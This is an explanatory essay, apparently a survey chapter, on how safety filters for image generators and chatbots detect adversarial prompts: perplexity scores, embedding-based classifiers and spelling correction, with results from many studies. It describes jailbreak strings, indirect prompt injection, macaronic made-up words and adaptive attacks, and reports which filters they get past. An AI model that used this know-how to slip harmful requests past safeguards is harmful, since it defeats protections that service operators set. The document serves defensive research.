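perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities, taking the *n*th root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same answer.

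Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of that is 0.1. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 10. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If one token were ten thousand times less likely, the perplexity would be 100.

The same odd token matters much less in a longer prompt, because perplexity is an average:

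| Tokens in the prompt | Perplexity without the odd token | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 40 | 10 | 13 |

A made-up word usually splits into several tokens, so it can raise the score by more than a single token could. Even so, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" should stand out far more as the whole prompt than inside a long description of a garden.

Windowed perplexity reduces this problem by cutting the prompt into short pieces, scoring each one separately, and flagging the prompt if any piece scores too high. With ten-token pieces, the odd token in the 40-token prompt would produce a score of 25 instead of 13.

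One advantage of averaging perplexity over a whole prompt is that a long request for a birthday card can include the name Esmae without scoring much higher, whereas a vocabulary filter that lacks the name always rejects the request. Windowed perplexity loses part of this advantage because a rare name stands out in a short piece of text, as a made-up word does.

A more direct test is a gibberish classifier, a model trained on examples of gibberish and ordinary text to estimate how likely a new text is to be gibberish. Its estimates depend on those examples, which may look nothing like image prompts.

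Both tests give each prompt a score, where a word list gives only a yes or no, and the service rejects prompts that score above a threshold it chooses. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but a higher bypass rate. The right threshold also depends on the language model that computes the score, so a perplexity of 500 in one study may not be equivalent to 500 in another.

### Results for image prompts

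Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, measured the perplexity of prompts from an older attack on image generators and from two versions of a newer one. They also ran a gibberish classifier on them. They compared these prompts with 200 human-written ones from I2P, a collection for testing whether image generators produce inappropriate content.

| Prompts | Mean perplexity | Share classified as gibberish |
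|---|---|---|
| Older attack | 4,736 | 100% |
| Newer attack, version A | 653 | 33% |
| Newer attack, version B | 569 | 26% |
| Human-written (I2P) | 505 | 51% |

Either test easily catches the older attack's prompts. The newer attack's prompts have nearly the same average perplexity as the human-written ones, and the classifier flagged them less often than it flagged the human-written ones. A service that rejected everything the classifier labeled as gibberish would have let through at least two thirds of the newer attack's prompts while rejecting half of the human-written prompts.

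Komaei Koma and colleagues chose the I2P prompts with the highest nudity scores. A service might well want to reject these, so the 51% is not a false positive rate on harmless prompts. But a gibberish classifier responds to a prompt's wording rather than its subject. It may have flagged so many because people often write image prompts as strings of names and tags with little grammar. If so, it would also flag many harmless prompts in that style, though the study doesn't measure how many.

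The averages also reveal little about individual prompts. A mean of 569 guarantees only that no more than 57% of the prompts scored 1,000 or higher. *AutoPrompt* (2025) scores prompts from several attacks with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Its variances correspond to a standard deviation of about 110 for its own fluent prompts and roughly 8,000 to 11,700 for three older sets. When scores vary as much as they do in the older sets, a few extremely strange strings can greatly raise the average, and other prompts from the same attack may score low enough to pass.

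Applying a threshold to both safe and unsafe prompts and counting how many of each it flags is more informative. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* for chat-based image services, where people build up a request over several messages and the system combines them. With a threshold of 400, the test flagged safe requests about as often as unsafe ones. With a threshold of 1,000, it flagged unsafe requests more often than safe ones but missed more than 80% of the unsafe ones.

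These results are probably worse than they would be for single prompts. Combining several short messages makes any text choppier, which raises the perplexity of safe requests too. Zhao and colleagues also made the safe requests by splitting up finished prompts, as they did for the unsafe ones, instead of using real conversations. Still, people do refine pictures over several messages, and a service that offers this has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when both are choppy.

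### Results for chatbots

There is more evidence about chatbots, where researchers have been testing perplexity filters since 2023. The attacks that prompted this work add a machine-generated string, which usually looks like gibberish, to a forbidden request so that the chatbot answers instead of refusing.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set its filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that those requests would pass and the filter would catch only the added strings. Across five chat models, the highest share of these attacks that got through was 1%, on one model, and the windowed version of the filter stopped them all.

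Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with one scoring model and 16% with another. Jain and colleagues considered losing about one ordinary request in ten "untenable". If only one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, as in the previous section's example, about 99% of the windowed filter's rejections would be mistakes even if it caught every attack.

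*GhostPrompt* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take both images and text as input. A perplexity filter flagged almost all the prompts with machine-generated endings, but its false positive rate was "unacceptably high".

Google DeepMind set a stricter limit on false positives when it tested ways to defend Gemini against instructions that attackers hide in material the model reads for a user, such as an email. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) chose a perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless data. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though its designers had developed it against a version of Gemini without the filter.

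The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against two that produced readable sentences. Shi and colleagues add that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. Image prompts probably have the same problem, since terms like "50mm, 8k, 16:9" don't read like ordinary prose.

The most lopsided result comes from *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of defences for chat models that people run on their own computers. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested 100 fluent adversarial prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six models. Their perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks.

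The 3,000 records come from only 100 different prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds, so the 346 successes amount to about 69 at each threshold. Zero detections among 100 prompts still means that the true detection rate for prompts like these is probably below 4%.

Pratap and colleagues argue that no perplexity threshold could block the attacks without rejecting most ordinary requests, because the attacks' perplexity is no higher than that of harmless text. This is plausible for fluent prompts, but the audit doesn't establish it, because it didn't measure how often the detector flags harmless prompts.

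Pratap and colleagues attribute the result to how the detector was deployed rather than how it was designed. Alon and Kamfonas, who originally developed the detector, found that nearly 90% of the strings from one older attack had a perplexity above 1,000, but warned that the method fails on prompts written by people. The audit used the detector against prompts of that kind.

### Do these tests make attacks more expensive?

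Jain and colleagues argue that a perplexity filter may still be useful even if attackers can get past it, as long as doing so takes a lot of work. The attack they studied needed 513,000 model evaluations to produce its strings, so they consider computation a real limit on attackers and see value in a defence that greatly increases the amount needed.

They tested this by making the attack program aim for both low perplexity and a harmful answer. The program had trouble doing both. At the strongest setting before the attack stopped working, its strings nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that setting, the attack was hardly more successful than making the harmful request directly. Depending on the length of the string, between 17% and 32% passed a windowed filter.

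This was good evidence in 2023, but Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the attack programs available at the time. Any chatbot can now write fluent text. The newer attack that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested needed an average of about 32 pictures per prompt, including failed attempts. The effort required for the two attacks isn't directly comparable, because one targeted chatbots and the other targeted image generators with their safety checks switched off. But 32 is a small number, and a perplexity filter would add little to the effort of an attack like the newer one, because its prompts already had a perplexity close to that of human writing.

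The filters remain useful against people who copy old strings, since many of them won't know how to make new ones. A perplexity filter can catch a garbled string that nobody has added to a blocklist, and so can a vocabulary filter if the string contains a word outside its dictionary. However, some machine-made strings consist entirely of dictionary words in a senseless order. A vocabulary filter would miss these, but a perplexity filter might catch them.

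### Detecting fluent adversarial text

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a lasting change partway through a prompt instead of a high average. It was designed to protect chatbots from attacks that add a machine-generated ending to a request, including endings that read fairly naturally.

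The detector uses entropy, which measures how widely the language model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. If one token gets all the probability, the entropy is 0. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. Perplexity instead depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

To establish what is normal, the detector first measures the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. It then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as a deviation *Z* from that normal level, and keeps a running total *W*:

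new *W* = the larger of 0 and (old *W* + *Z*)

The total starts at 0 and never goes below it. If it reaches a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Here are two invented six-token prompts:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, *Z* | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Ordinary prompt, *W* | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompt, *Z* | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
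| Adversarial prompt, *W* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With a threshold of 3, the adversarial prompt triggers an alarm at its fifth token and the ordinary prompt never does. A test based on the largest single deviation would have picked the ordinary prompt instead, because it has a deviation of 2. The adversarial prompt's running total was last at 0 at the second token, so the suspicious part probably starts at the third.

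Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on six chat models, with 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. They report AUC, on which guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation of the two groups scores 1:

| Method | AUC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Windowed perplexity, best window size for each model | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Running total of entropy | 0.82 to 0.91 |

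Whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing because Alshaalan and Rodrigues had chosen harmless prompts with about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks. The result doesn't show how perplexity would do on ordinary requests. Windowed perplexity did fairly well even on this difficult set. The new method was a modest improvement, with a higher AUC on four models, a tie on one and a slightly lower AUC on another.

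Most of the improvement seems to come from keeping a running total, and entropy may not be needed. On one model, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also kept a running total of how surprising each actual token was, the quantity that perplexity averages. This raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.92.

They suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier made by Meta. In a test with 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were adversarial, this avoided between 17% and 22% of the calls to LLaMA Guard, depending on its version, with similar overall accuracy. An odd but harmless prompt then gets a second check, which takes some computing time, instead of being blocked outright. But LLaMA Guard never checks a fluent adversarial prompt that the detector misses.

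The method would need changes before it could check image prompts. CLIP and T5's encoder don't predict the next token when they encode a prompt, so a service that used them would have to run a separate language model. Services that already use a language model to rewrite prompts could get the probabilities with less extra computation. The method would also need a different baseline for normal text, since image prompts can be lists of artists and camera settings, unlike a system prompt written in full sentences.

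A running total also works only on some attacks, because it needs several unusual tokens in a row. An adversarial image prompt may have only one odd word in an otherwise natural sentence, like "maintenance" in the sentence about the dog's nose, or none at all, as in "A small feathered animal with a beak."

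## Can a filter judge the embedding instead of the words?

An image generator draws a bird for "uccoisegeljaros" because of the embedding its text encoder assigns to the string, so a filter could ignore the spelling and check whether the embedding represents a bird. In principle, it could also catch plain descriptions and odd combinations of dictionary words, and it would not reject a surname just because it is rare.

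Suppose a service prohibits birds and rejects any text whose cosine similarity to "bird" is 0.9 or higher. With invented two-number embeddings, where "bird" is (4, 3), three texts might come out like this:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to "bird" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| uccoisegeljaros | (24, 7) | 117/125 = 0.94 | rejected, correctly |
| aeroplane | (12, 5) | 63/65 = 0.97 | rejected, wrongly |
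| lorry | (−3, 4) | 0/25 = 0 | accepted, correctly |

The filter catches a made-up word that nobody had listed. But it also rejects "aeroplane", which might lie close to "bird" because captions mention both alongside wings and sky. Raising the limit to 0.98 would allow "aeroplane" but also the made-up word, so no single limit classifies all three texts correctly.

### Distance to a banned concept

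Simply measuring the similarity between embeddings works badly on real prompts. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to compare prompts with a list of 578 harmful concepts. The AUC was 0.70 when the harmful prompts named a concept outright, but 0.50, the same as guessing, when an adversarial string had replaced the concept. A prompt's embedding reflects all of its words, so one prohibited subject can have little effect on it.

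Latent Guard tries to fix this with a small trained layer on top of CLIP's text encoder. For each concept on the list, it works as follows:

1. CLIP encodes the prompt and the concept separately.
2. The trained layer compares the concept with every token in the prompt and gives more weight to related tokens. If the concept is "bird" and the prompt is "a sparrow on a branch", most of the weight should go to "sparrow".
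3. The layer combines the weighted tokens into a new embedding of the prompt and also produces a new embedding of the concept.
4. The filter rejects the prompt if the two new embeddings are too similar.

A language model wrote the training data by producing prompts about each harmful concept, then rewriting each prompt to remove the concept and keep the rest. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training on 32,528 prompts of each kind pulled the harmful prompts towards their concepts and pushed the harmless versions away. Without the harmless versions, the AUC on adversarial strings fell from 0.91 to 0.59.

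The table shows how often each method classified prompts correctly, depending on how the harmful prompts expressed the concept:

| Method | Named outright | Synonym | Adversarial string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Language model asked to judge | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The language model did better on adversarial strings, but it took 0.38 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard's extra layer took about a thousandth of a second. A service can also add a concept to Latent Guard's list without retraining the filter. On 145 concepts absent from its training data, Latent Guard was between 82% and 87% accurate.

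The list still has to be fairly complete. On an outside collection of prompts, accuracy was 79% with all 578 concepts and 55% with a tenth of them. Accuracy was only 70% on another collection, even though Liu and colleagues had tuned the limit to each collection.

The Latent Guard paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The test with concepts named outright had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and Latent Guard misclassified 13.2% of the total. If it made both kinds of error equally often, it rejected about 13% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were hard to classify because each differed from a harmful one by little more than the concept.

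### Turning the embedding back into text

*GuardT2I*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues (not the SneakyPrompt team), describes a filter in which a language model receives the prompt's embedding and writes a sentence to match it. For an ordinary prompt, that sentence should be almost the same as what the user typed. "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" came back unchanged. For "a uccoisegeljaros on a branch", the model would ideally write something like "a bird on a branch".

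GuardT2I then runs two checks. It looks for 25 banned words in the rewritten text, and it uses another model to measure how similar the rewritten text is to the original prompt. If the two differ too much, it rejects the prompt, on the theory that the user was hiding something. The similarity check is the more accurate of the two, with an average AUC of 0.95 on its own across four sets of adversarial prompts, compared with 0.60 for the word list.

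Yang and colleagues trained the model on 10 million captions from the web and their embeddings. They did not need to label any captions as harmful or collect adversarial prompts. They left the captions unfiltered because a model trained without descriptions of prohibited subjects couldn't generate them.

In tests on six sets of harmful prompts, the filter had to reject an average of 19% of legitimate prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The share of legitimate prompts rejected ranged from 0.35% to 42%, depending on the set. When the filter was adjusted to reject 5% of legitimate prompts, an average of 11.68% of attacks succeeded.

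The similarity check can also penalise rare words. GuardT2I decoded the prompt "an image with the words malayalam and kavithakali" as "an image with the words in kavali and kavali". The similarity between the two was 0.69, so it rejected the prompt. Malayalam is a language with tens of millions of speakers in southern India. Yang and colleagues consider such errors less harmful because the generator would struggle to draw these terms anyway. That may be true, but users would probably find an image with slightly misspelt words more useful than a refusal.

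A different limit would not have solved this. A request for a fake news photograph of Donald Trump scored 0.74 and got through, so any limit low enough to accept the Malayalam prompt would also have accepted that request. Yang and colleagues suggest adding his name to the list of banned words. Like a vocabulary filter, GuardT2I can reject a prompt because of one unusual word, but its decision depends on whether the language model can recover the word from the embedding, which nobody can check by reading a list.

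### Classifying the end of the text

Another approach is to train a classifier on the embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP's summary embedding, the 768 numbers at the marker that ends the text. The study found that, for every prompt in two test collections, the end marker drew on the other tokens more than any other position did.

SafeGuider uses a small network to give each prompt a safety score from 0 to 1. The network was trained on about 80% of a dataset containing 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 harmful prompts in more or less natural language, and 2,000 harmful prompts containing machine-made strings. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes through unchanged. Otherwise, SafeGuider searches for tokens to delete until the remaining prompt scores as safe, and the generator draws from that. A harmless prompt flagged by mistake therefore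 produces a changed picture instead of being blocked.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier missed between 0.01% and 5.48% of harmful prompts, depending on the test set. FLUX.1, a newer generator, uses both CLIP and T5, so Qi and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for T5. The highest miss rate on FLUX.1 was 6.44%. The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.70% and 0.15% of the captions in two collections.

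Captions are a poor substitute for real prompts, however. A typical harmless example was "A lady flying a kite during the day in a park", while one of the harmful examples names an illustrator and mentions ArtStation, as about a fifth of the prompts in DiffusionDB do. A classifier trained on such data could partly learn to tell captions from image prompts, so it would score very well on this test but reject many ordinary users' harmless prompts.

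One result suggests that this may be happening. The 5.48% came from a set of human-written prompts with sexual themes. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced detectable nudity for only about 60% of those prompts, but SafeGuider flagged about 95% of them on that model. At least a third of the set therefore seems to have been flagged despite producing no detectable nudity. Some of those prompts may still deserve rejection, and the detector may have missed some nudity. Running SafeGuider on a log of ordinary image prompts would help settle the matter.

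### Looking inside the encoder

In *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue against using the final embedding, which summarizes the whole prompt, to detect harmful prompts. When they plotted these embeddings for more than 35,000 prompts in two dimensions, the harmful and harmless ones overlapped heavily. Qi and colleagues had found clear clusters in the embeddings of their prompts. The two teams used different prompts, and points that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in the full 768.

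Wang and colleagues' detector, HiddenGuard, reads the encoder's intermediate results. Each layer of the encoder has several attention heads, which are components that gather information from different tokens. The version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Some heads separated harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than others, and individual heads responded mainly to particular kinds of content, such as violence.

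For each head, a standard statistical method finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It looks for a direction along which the groups' averages are far apart and the prompts within each group are close together. If *c* is the head's output at the end of the text and *u* is this direction, the head's score is:

score = (c · u) / ‖u‖

Suppose *u* is (3, 4). A prompt with *c* = (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and one with *c* = (−4, 1) scores (−12 + 4)/5 = −1.6. HiddenGuard averages the scores of all the heads and, by default, treats the prompt as harmful if the average is positive.

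Wang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 randomly chosen prompts and tested it on the rest of their collection, along with Latent Guard and GuardT2I. The last column of the table shows what share of rejections would be correct if one prompt in a thousand were harmful:

| Filter | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts rejected | Rejections that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
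| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| HiddenGuard | 96.6% | 0.85% | 10% |

The 14.0% for Latent Guard is close to the rough estimate from its own accuracy figures. HiddenGuard did far better than the other two, but it was trained on prompts from the same sources as the test. Its harmless prompts were also captions, so the concern about style applies here too. However, a version trained without machine-made adversarial prompts still detected 96.2%, which suggests the detector isn't just recognising the garbled look of particular attacks.

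Estimates of GuardT2I's false positive rate vary widely. Wang and colleagues measured 7.8%, but in tests by Qi and colleagues the filter rejected 73% of the captions in one collection and 48% in another. Neither team explains the difference. GuardT2I depends on a similarity limit, and one that suits clean descriptions of photographs may be far too strict for messier text. A service would have to set the limit using its own users' prompts.

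### Scoring each token

A filter could also score every token separately, so that a long, otherwise harmless prompt doesn't dilute the one word that matters. For "a uccoisegeljaros on a branch", it would compare the embedding at each position with that of "bird" and reject the prompt if any was too close. CLIP computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it, so the embedding of the made-up word's last token could reflect the whole word, even if "ucc" alone means little.

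But each token adds another chance of a false alarm, as each word does with a vocabulary filter. To keep false alarms rare, the filter would need a much stricter threshold for flagging a single token than for flagging a whole prompt, so it would miss more made-up words.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a token's embedding includes the meaning of earlier tokens, so "branch" may score high only because a bird was mentioned before it. This doesn't affect a decision about the whole prompt, but it matters if the service wants to tell the user which word to change. They therefore use the encoder's attention weights to estimate how much each token contributed by itself.

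To test this, they took 100 harmful prompts and removed tokens one by one, starting with the largest estimated contribution. HiddenGuard's score fell faster than when they removed tokens at random or in order of plain CLIP similarity to the term "NSFW". This is decent evidence that the method finds the words HiddenGuard responds to, but it doesn't show that those words are the ones that affect the picture, because the test measured success with HiddenGuard's own score.

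Scoring tokens separately seems best suited to prompts that hide a subject in one word. No single word in "A small feathered animal with a beak" means "bird", so the filter would have to rely on the meaning that builds up towards the end of the sentence.

### Macaronic words against an embedding filter

The most direct test of an embedding filter against made-up words comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MacPrompt*. They automated the construction of macaronic words like Millière's and used the resulting pictures to improve each word. They also counted how often the words worked, which the 2022 papers had not done. These are the results for harmless subjects on Stable Diffusion, most likely version 2.1, which they used for their main tests:

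| Subject | Success with one picture | At least one success in five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 96% | 100% |
| Car | 92% | 100% |
| Cat | 86% | 98% |
| Bird | 70% | 94% |

An example for dogs is "nikchocahund", which ends with the German word for dog. The success rates are for words the program had already tuned, so a word made up by hand would probably work less often. They still show that macaronic words can produce a chosen subject very reliably.

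Ye and colleagues also tested prompts for prohibited content against three filters. These are the bypass rates:

| Filter | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 100% | 100% |
| Latent Guard | 82% | 80% |
| Text classifier | 70% | 98% |

Latent Guard stopped only about a fifth of the prompts. A vocabulary filter would have rejected nearly all of them by construction, but Ye and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test GuardT2I, SafeGuider or HiddenGuard.

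Macaronic words were not unusually good at getting past Latent Guard. Another attack in the same comparison replaces prohibited expressions with descriptions of things that look similar. Its bypass rates were 98% for sexual content and 92% for violence. A vocabulary filter would be unlikely to reject those descriptions.

The test may be somewhat unfair to Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues built it on the CLIP encoder used by Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP. Ye and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they retrained the filter for the new encoder. If they didn't, the filter and the generator were using different embeddings, which defeats the purpose of the design. The bypass rates also count every prompt that got through, regardless of the picture it produced.

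Ye and colleagues report success rates of 65% on DALL-E 3 and 96% on ByteDance's Doubao, so macaronic words were still a practical problem years after Millière described them. Both services may use several checks at once, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of filter failed.

### Are made-up words close to real ones?

Daras and Dimakis suspected that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has an embedding close to that of "bird". Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for macaronic words. When they plotted the embeddings of prompts about dogs, cats, cars and birds, the original prompts and their macaronic versions formed separate groups, although the embeddings of the resulting pictures clustered together. If the text embeddings are far apart, it is hard to see how the generator produces the right subject.

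The conflict is smaller than it looks, partly because Daras and Dimakis never measured an embedding. The plot also exaggerates the distance. The average cosine similarity between the original and macaronic prompts was fairly high, between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the subject. But the macaronic prompts were at least as similar to safe prompts, which is what matters for a filter. For birds, the similarity was 0.895 to the original prompts and 0.896 to the safe ones. Prompts that share most of their words will have similar embeddings whatever the remaining word means, so this similarity is very weak evidence of whether a prompt would produce a bird.

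A made-up word can also share the one property that matters while differing in everything else. Suppose that an embedding has three entries, and the generator draws a bird whenever the first entry is 3 or more:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to "bird" | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (3, 4, 0) | 1 | bird |
| macaronic word | (3, 0, 4) | 9/25 = 0.36 | bird |
| lorry | (0, 4, 3) | 16/25 = 0.64 | lorry |

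The other two entries might reflect the language or spelling of a word. By cosine similarity, "lorry" is closer to "bird" than the macaronic word is, yet only the macaronic word produces a bird. A filter that compares whole embeddings would therefore misjudge at least one of the two words at any threshold, while a filter trained to read the first entry would classify both correctly. This picture is simplified, but it fits both the results of Ye and colleagues and the poor performance of plain similarity in the Latent Guard tests.

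It also matters which part of which encoder each study examined:

| Study | Encoder | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Daras and Dimakis | DALL-E 2's, which they couldn't read | only the pictures |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | all tokens, weighted by their relevance to a concept |
| Qi and colleagues | mainly CLIP, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | the final layer, at the end of the text |
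| Wang and colleagues | CLIP and T5 | attention heads in every layer, at the end of the text |
| Ye and colleagues | CLIP, version not stated | whole prompts |

None of these studies measured the token-by-token distance between a macaronic word and the real word in the generator's own text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the embeddings of all the tokens, so two prompts could have different summary embeddings and still be similar at the position that produces the bird.

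The choice of test strings also helps explain why Latent Guard did well in one paper and badly in another. Liu and colleagues made their adversarial strings with a program that searched for text with the same embedding as the original prompt. Ye and colleagues used a program that adjusted its words based only on the pictures, so nothing kept the text embeddings close to the original prompt's.

### Does sharing the generator's encoder close the gap?

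A filter and a generator process the same prompt with different aims and different internal representations, so a change in wording can hide a subject from the filter and still produce it in the picture. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) call this the "filter-generator discrepancy" in *Mind the Gap*. A filter that uses the generator's own encoder removes one cause of the discrepancy, because both then start from the same tokens and embeddings.

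The filter may still use less of that information than the generator does. When Qi and colleagues replaced only the end-of-text embedding of a harmful prompt with that of a harmless one, SafeGuider could no longer detect the harmful prompt. They argue that this isn't a practical attack because users can only type words, and no prompt would produce that mixture of embeddings. That seems right for the exact mixture, but a typed prompt might come close enough to evade the filter.

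Attacks designed with full knowledge of a filter give a better idea of how much of the gap remains. Three of the papers adapted the same attack program, which tries to get past the filter and produce the prohibited picture at the same time:

| Filter | Highest success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|
| GuardT2I | 16%, or 24% with twice as many steps |
| SafeGuider | 1.84% |
| HiddenGuard | 28%, or 6% after further training |

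These figures can't be used to rank the filters, because the teams used different prompts and judged the pictures differently. The attack on HiddenGuard's generator had succeeded 75% of the time with only a check for sensitive words. Wang and colleagues then added 25 successful adversarial prompts to the training data and gave them extra weight, which reduced the rate from 28% to 6%.

In the GuardT2I tests, the attack had difficulty because changing the embedding enough to satisfy the filter tended to remove the subject from the picture too. As Yang and colleagues made the program put more emphasis on getting past the filter, the bypass rate rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of prompts getting through that produced prohibited pictures fell from 36% to 13%. This is less of a problem for an attacker facing a vocabulary filter, who can replace a word without moving the embedding very far.

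This is good evidence that sharing the encoder helps, but only against one kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues noted in their 2024 survey that defences such as Latent Guard and GuardT2I mainly dealt with random noise words and neglected word substitutions and prompts written by language models. SafeGuider and HiddenGuard have since done well on some natural-language prompts, but nobody seems to have tested either on macaronic words.

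A shared encoder also ties the filter to one generator. When a service changes its encoder, it has to retrain the filter and set new limits, whereas a word list keeps working. HiddenGuard detected 95.4% of harmful prompts with T5 and rejected 1.0% of harmless ones, so the method isn't limited to CLIP. No one has yet tested whether it works as well with the large language models that many generators now use as encoders.

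## What can a filter do with an unknown word other than reject it?

Looking up a word takes almost no computation, but rejecting a prompt because a word isn't on the list hurts ordinary users. The service could instead correct the word's spelling, have a language model rewrite the prompt, ask the user what the word means, send the prompt to a stricter check, or generate the picture and check that.

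### Correcting the spelling

The best evidence on spelling correction comes from a study of film reviews. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. Changing a single character in a review, chosen to do the most damage, cut the program's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, worse than guessing. They then ran the reviews through a spelling corrector before passing them to the program.

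The corrector is a small neural network that receives the first letter of each word, the last letter, and the letters in between without their order. "Brigde" and "bridge" therefore look identical to it. It uses the surrounding words as well, and picks the most likely word from a list of 10,000. When nothing on the list fits, it can pass the word on unchanged, ask a second corrector with a list of about 78,000 words, or put in a neutral word such as "a". Pruthi and colleagues tried all three:

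| Treatment of unrecognised words | Accuracy, no attack | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask the second corrector | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second corrector made the fewest mistakes, getting 6.9 words in 100 wrong, compared with 10.6 with the neutral word. But the neutral word gave slightly better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by counting how many distinct inputs an attacker can produce by misspelling one word. When the corrector passed unrecognised words on, about 30% of the misspellings gave the program a distinct input, compared with 11% when it used the neutral word. An attacker with fewer distinct inputs to try is less likely to find one that works.

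In an image service, a spelling corrector would fix "a lorry on a brigde" and spare the user a rejection. It would help much less against macaronic words. Pruthi and colleagues trained their corrector to undo added, dropped, swapped and mistyped letters, but "uccoisegeljaros" is more than a few letters away from any word for a bird. The corrector would probably not recognise it, so the result would depend on how it handles unrecognised words. If it passes the string on unchanged, the attack remains intact. If it replaces the string with "a", the prompt becomes "a a on a branch", which removes the made-up word, though the generator might still add a bird because birds often sit on branches.

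Correcting an unknown word works only if the generator receives the corrected text. If the service corrects a copy for its filter and sends the original to the generator, the generator draws from a prompt that the filter didn't check.

Names are again the main problem. In a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, using the neutral word lowered accuracy from 89% to 84% even without an attack, because the corrector had altered correctly spelled names. That test had only 200 examples, but the explanation is convincing. In an image prompt, "a birthday card for Esmae" would become "a birthday card for a". A corrector can also create a forbidden word, for instance by changing the surname "Byrd" to "bird" on a service that prohibits birds.

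Another option is to train the model itself on misspelt text, a defence described in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). On the film reviews, this raised accuracy under attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%. For image generators, Zhang and colleagues warn that retraining CLIP on a small set of garbled prompts would make it worse at processing ordinary text.

### Rewriting the prompt

A language model can use the whole sentence to guess what an odd word means. If it turns "a uccoisegeljaros on a branch" into "a bird on a branch", an ordinary blocklist that contains "bird" can reject the result. Translating every prompt into English also means the service needs only one blocklist, although translation can introduce double meanings.

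The check has to come after the rewriting. Otherwise, a rewriter that deciphers made-up words would make some attacks work better.

Rewriting can also change what the user asked for. *OVERT* used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to rewrite harmless prompts that sounded risky, with instructions to keep the meaning and avoid a refusal. Human judges then checked the results. For prompts that touched on illegal activities, refusals by the web version of DALL-E 3 fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept the original meaning. For sexual topics, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, and 66.2% kept the meaning. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved the meaning, but replacing the sensitive term often changed it.

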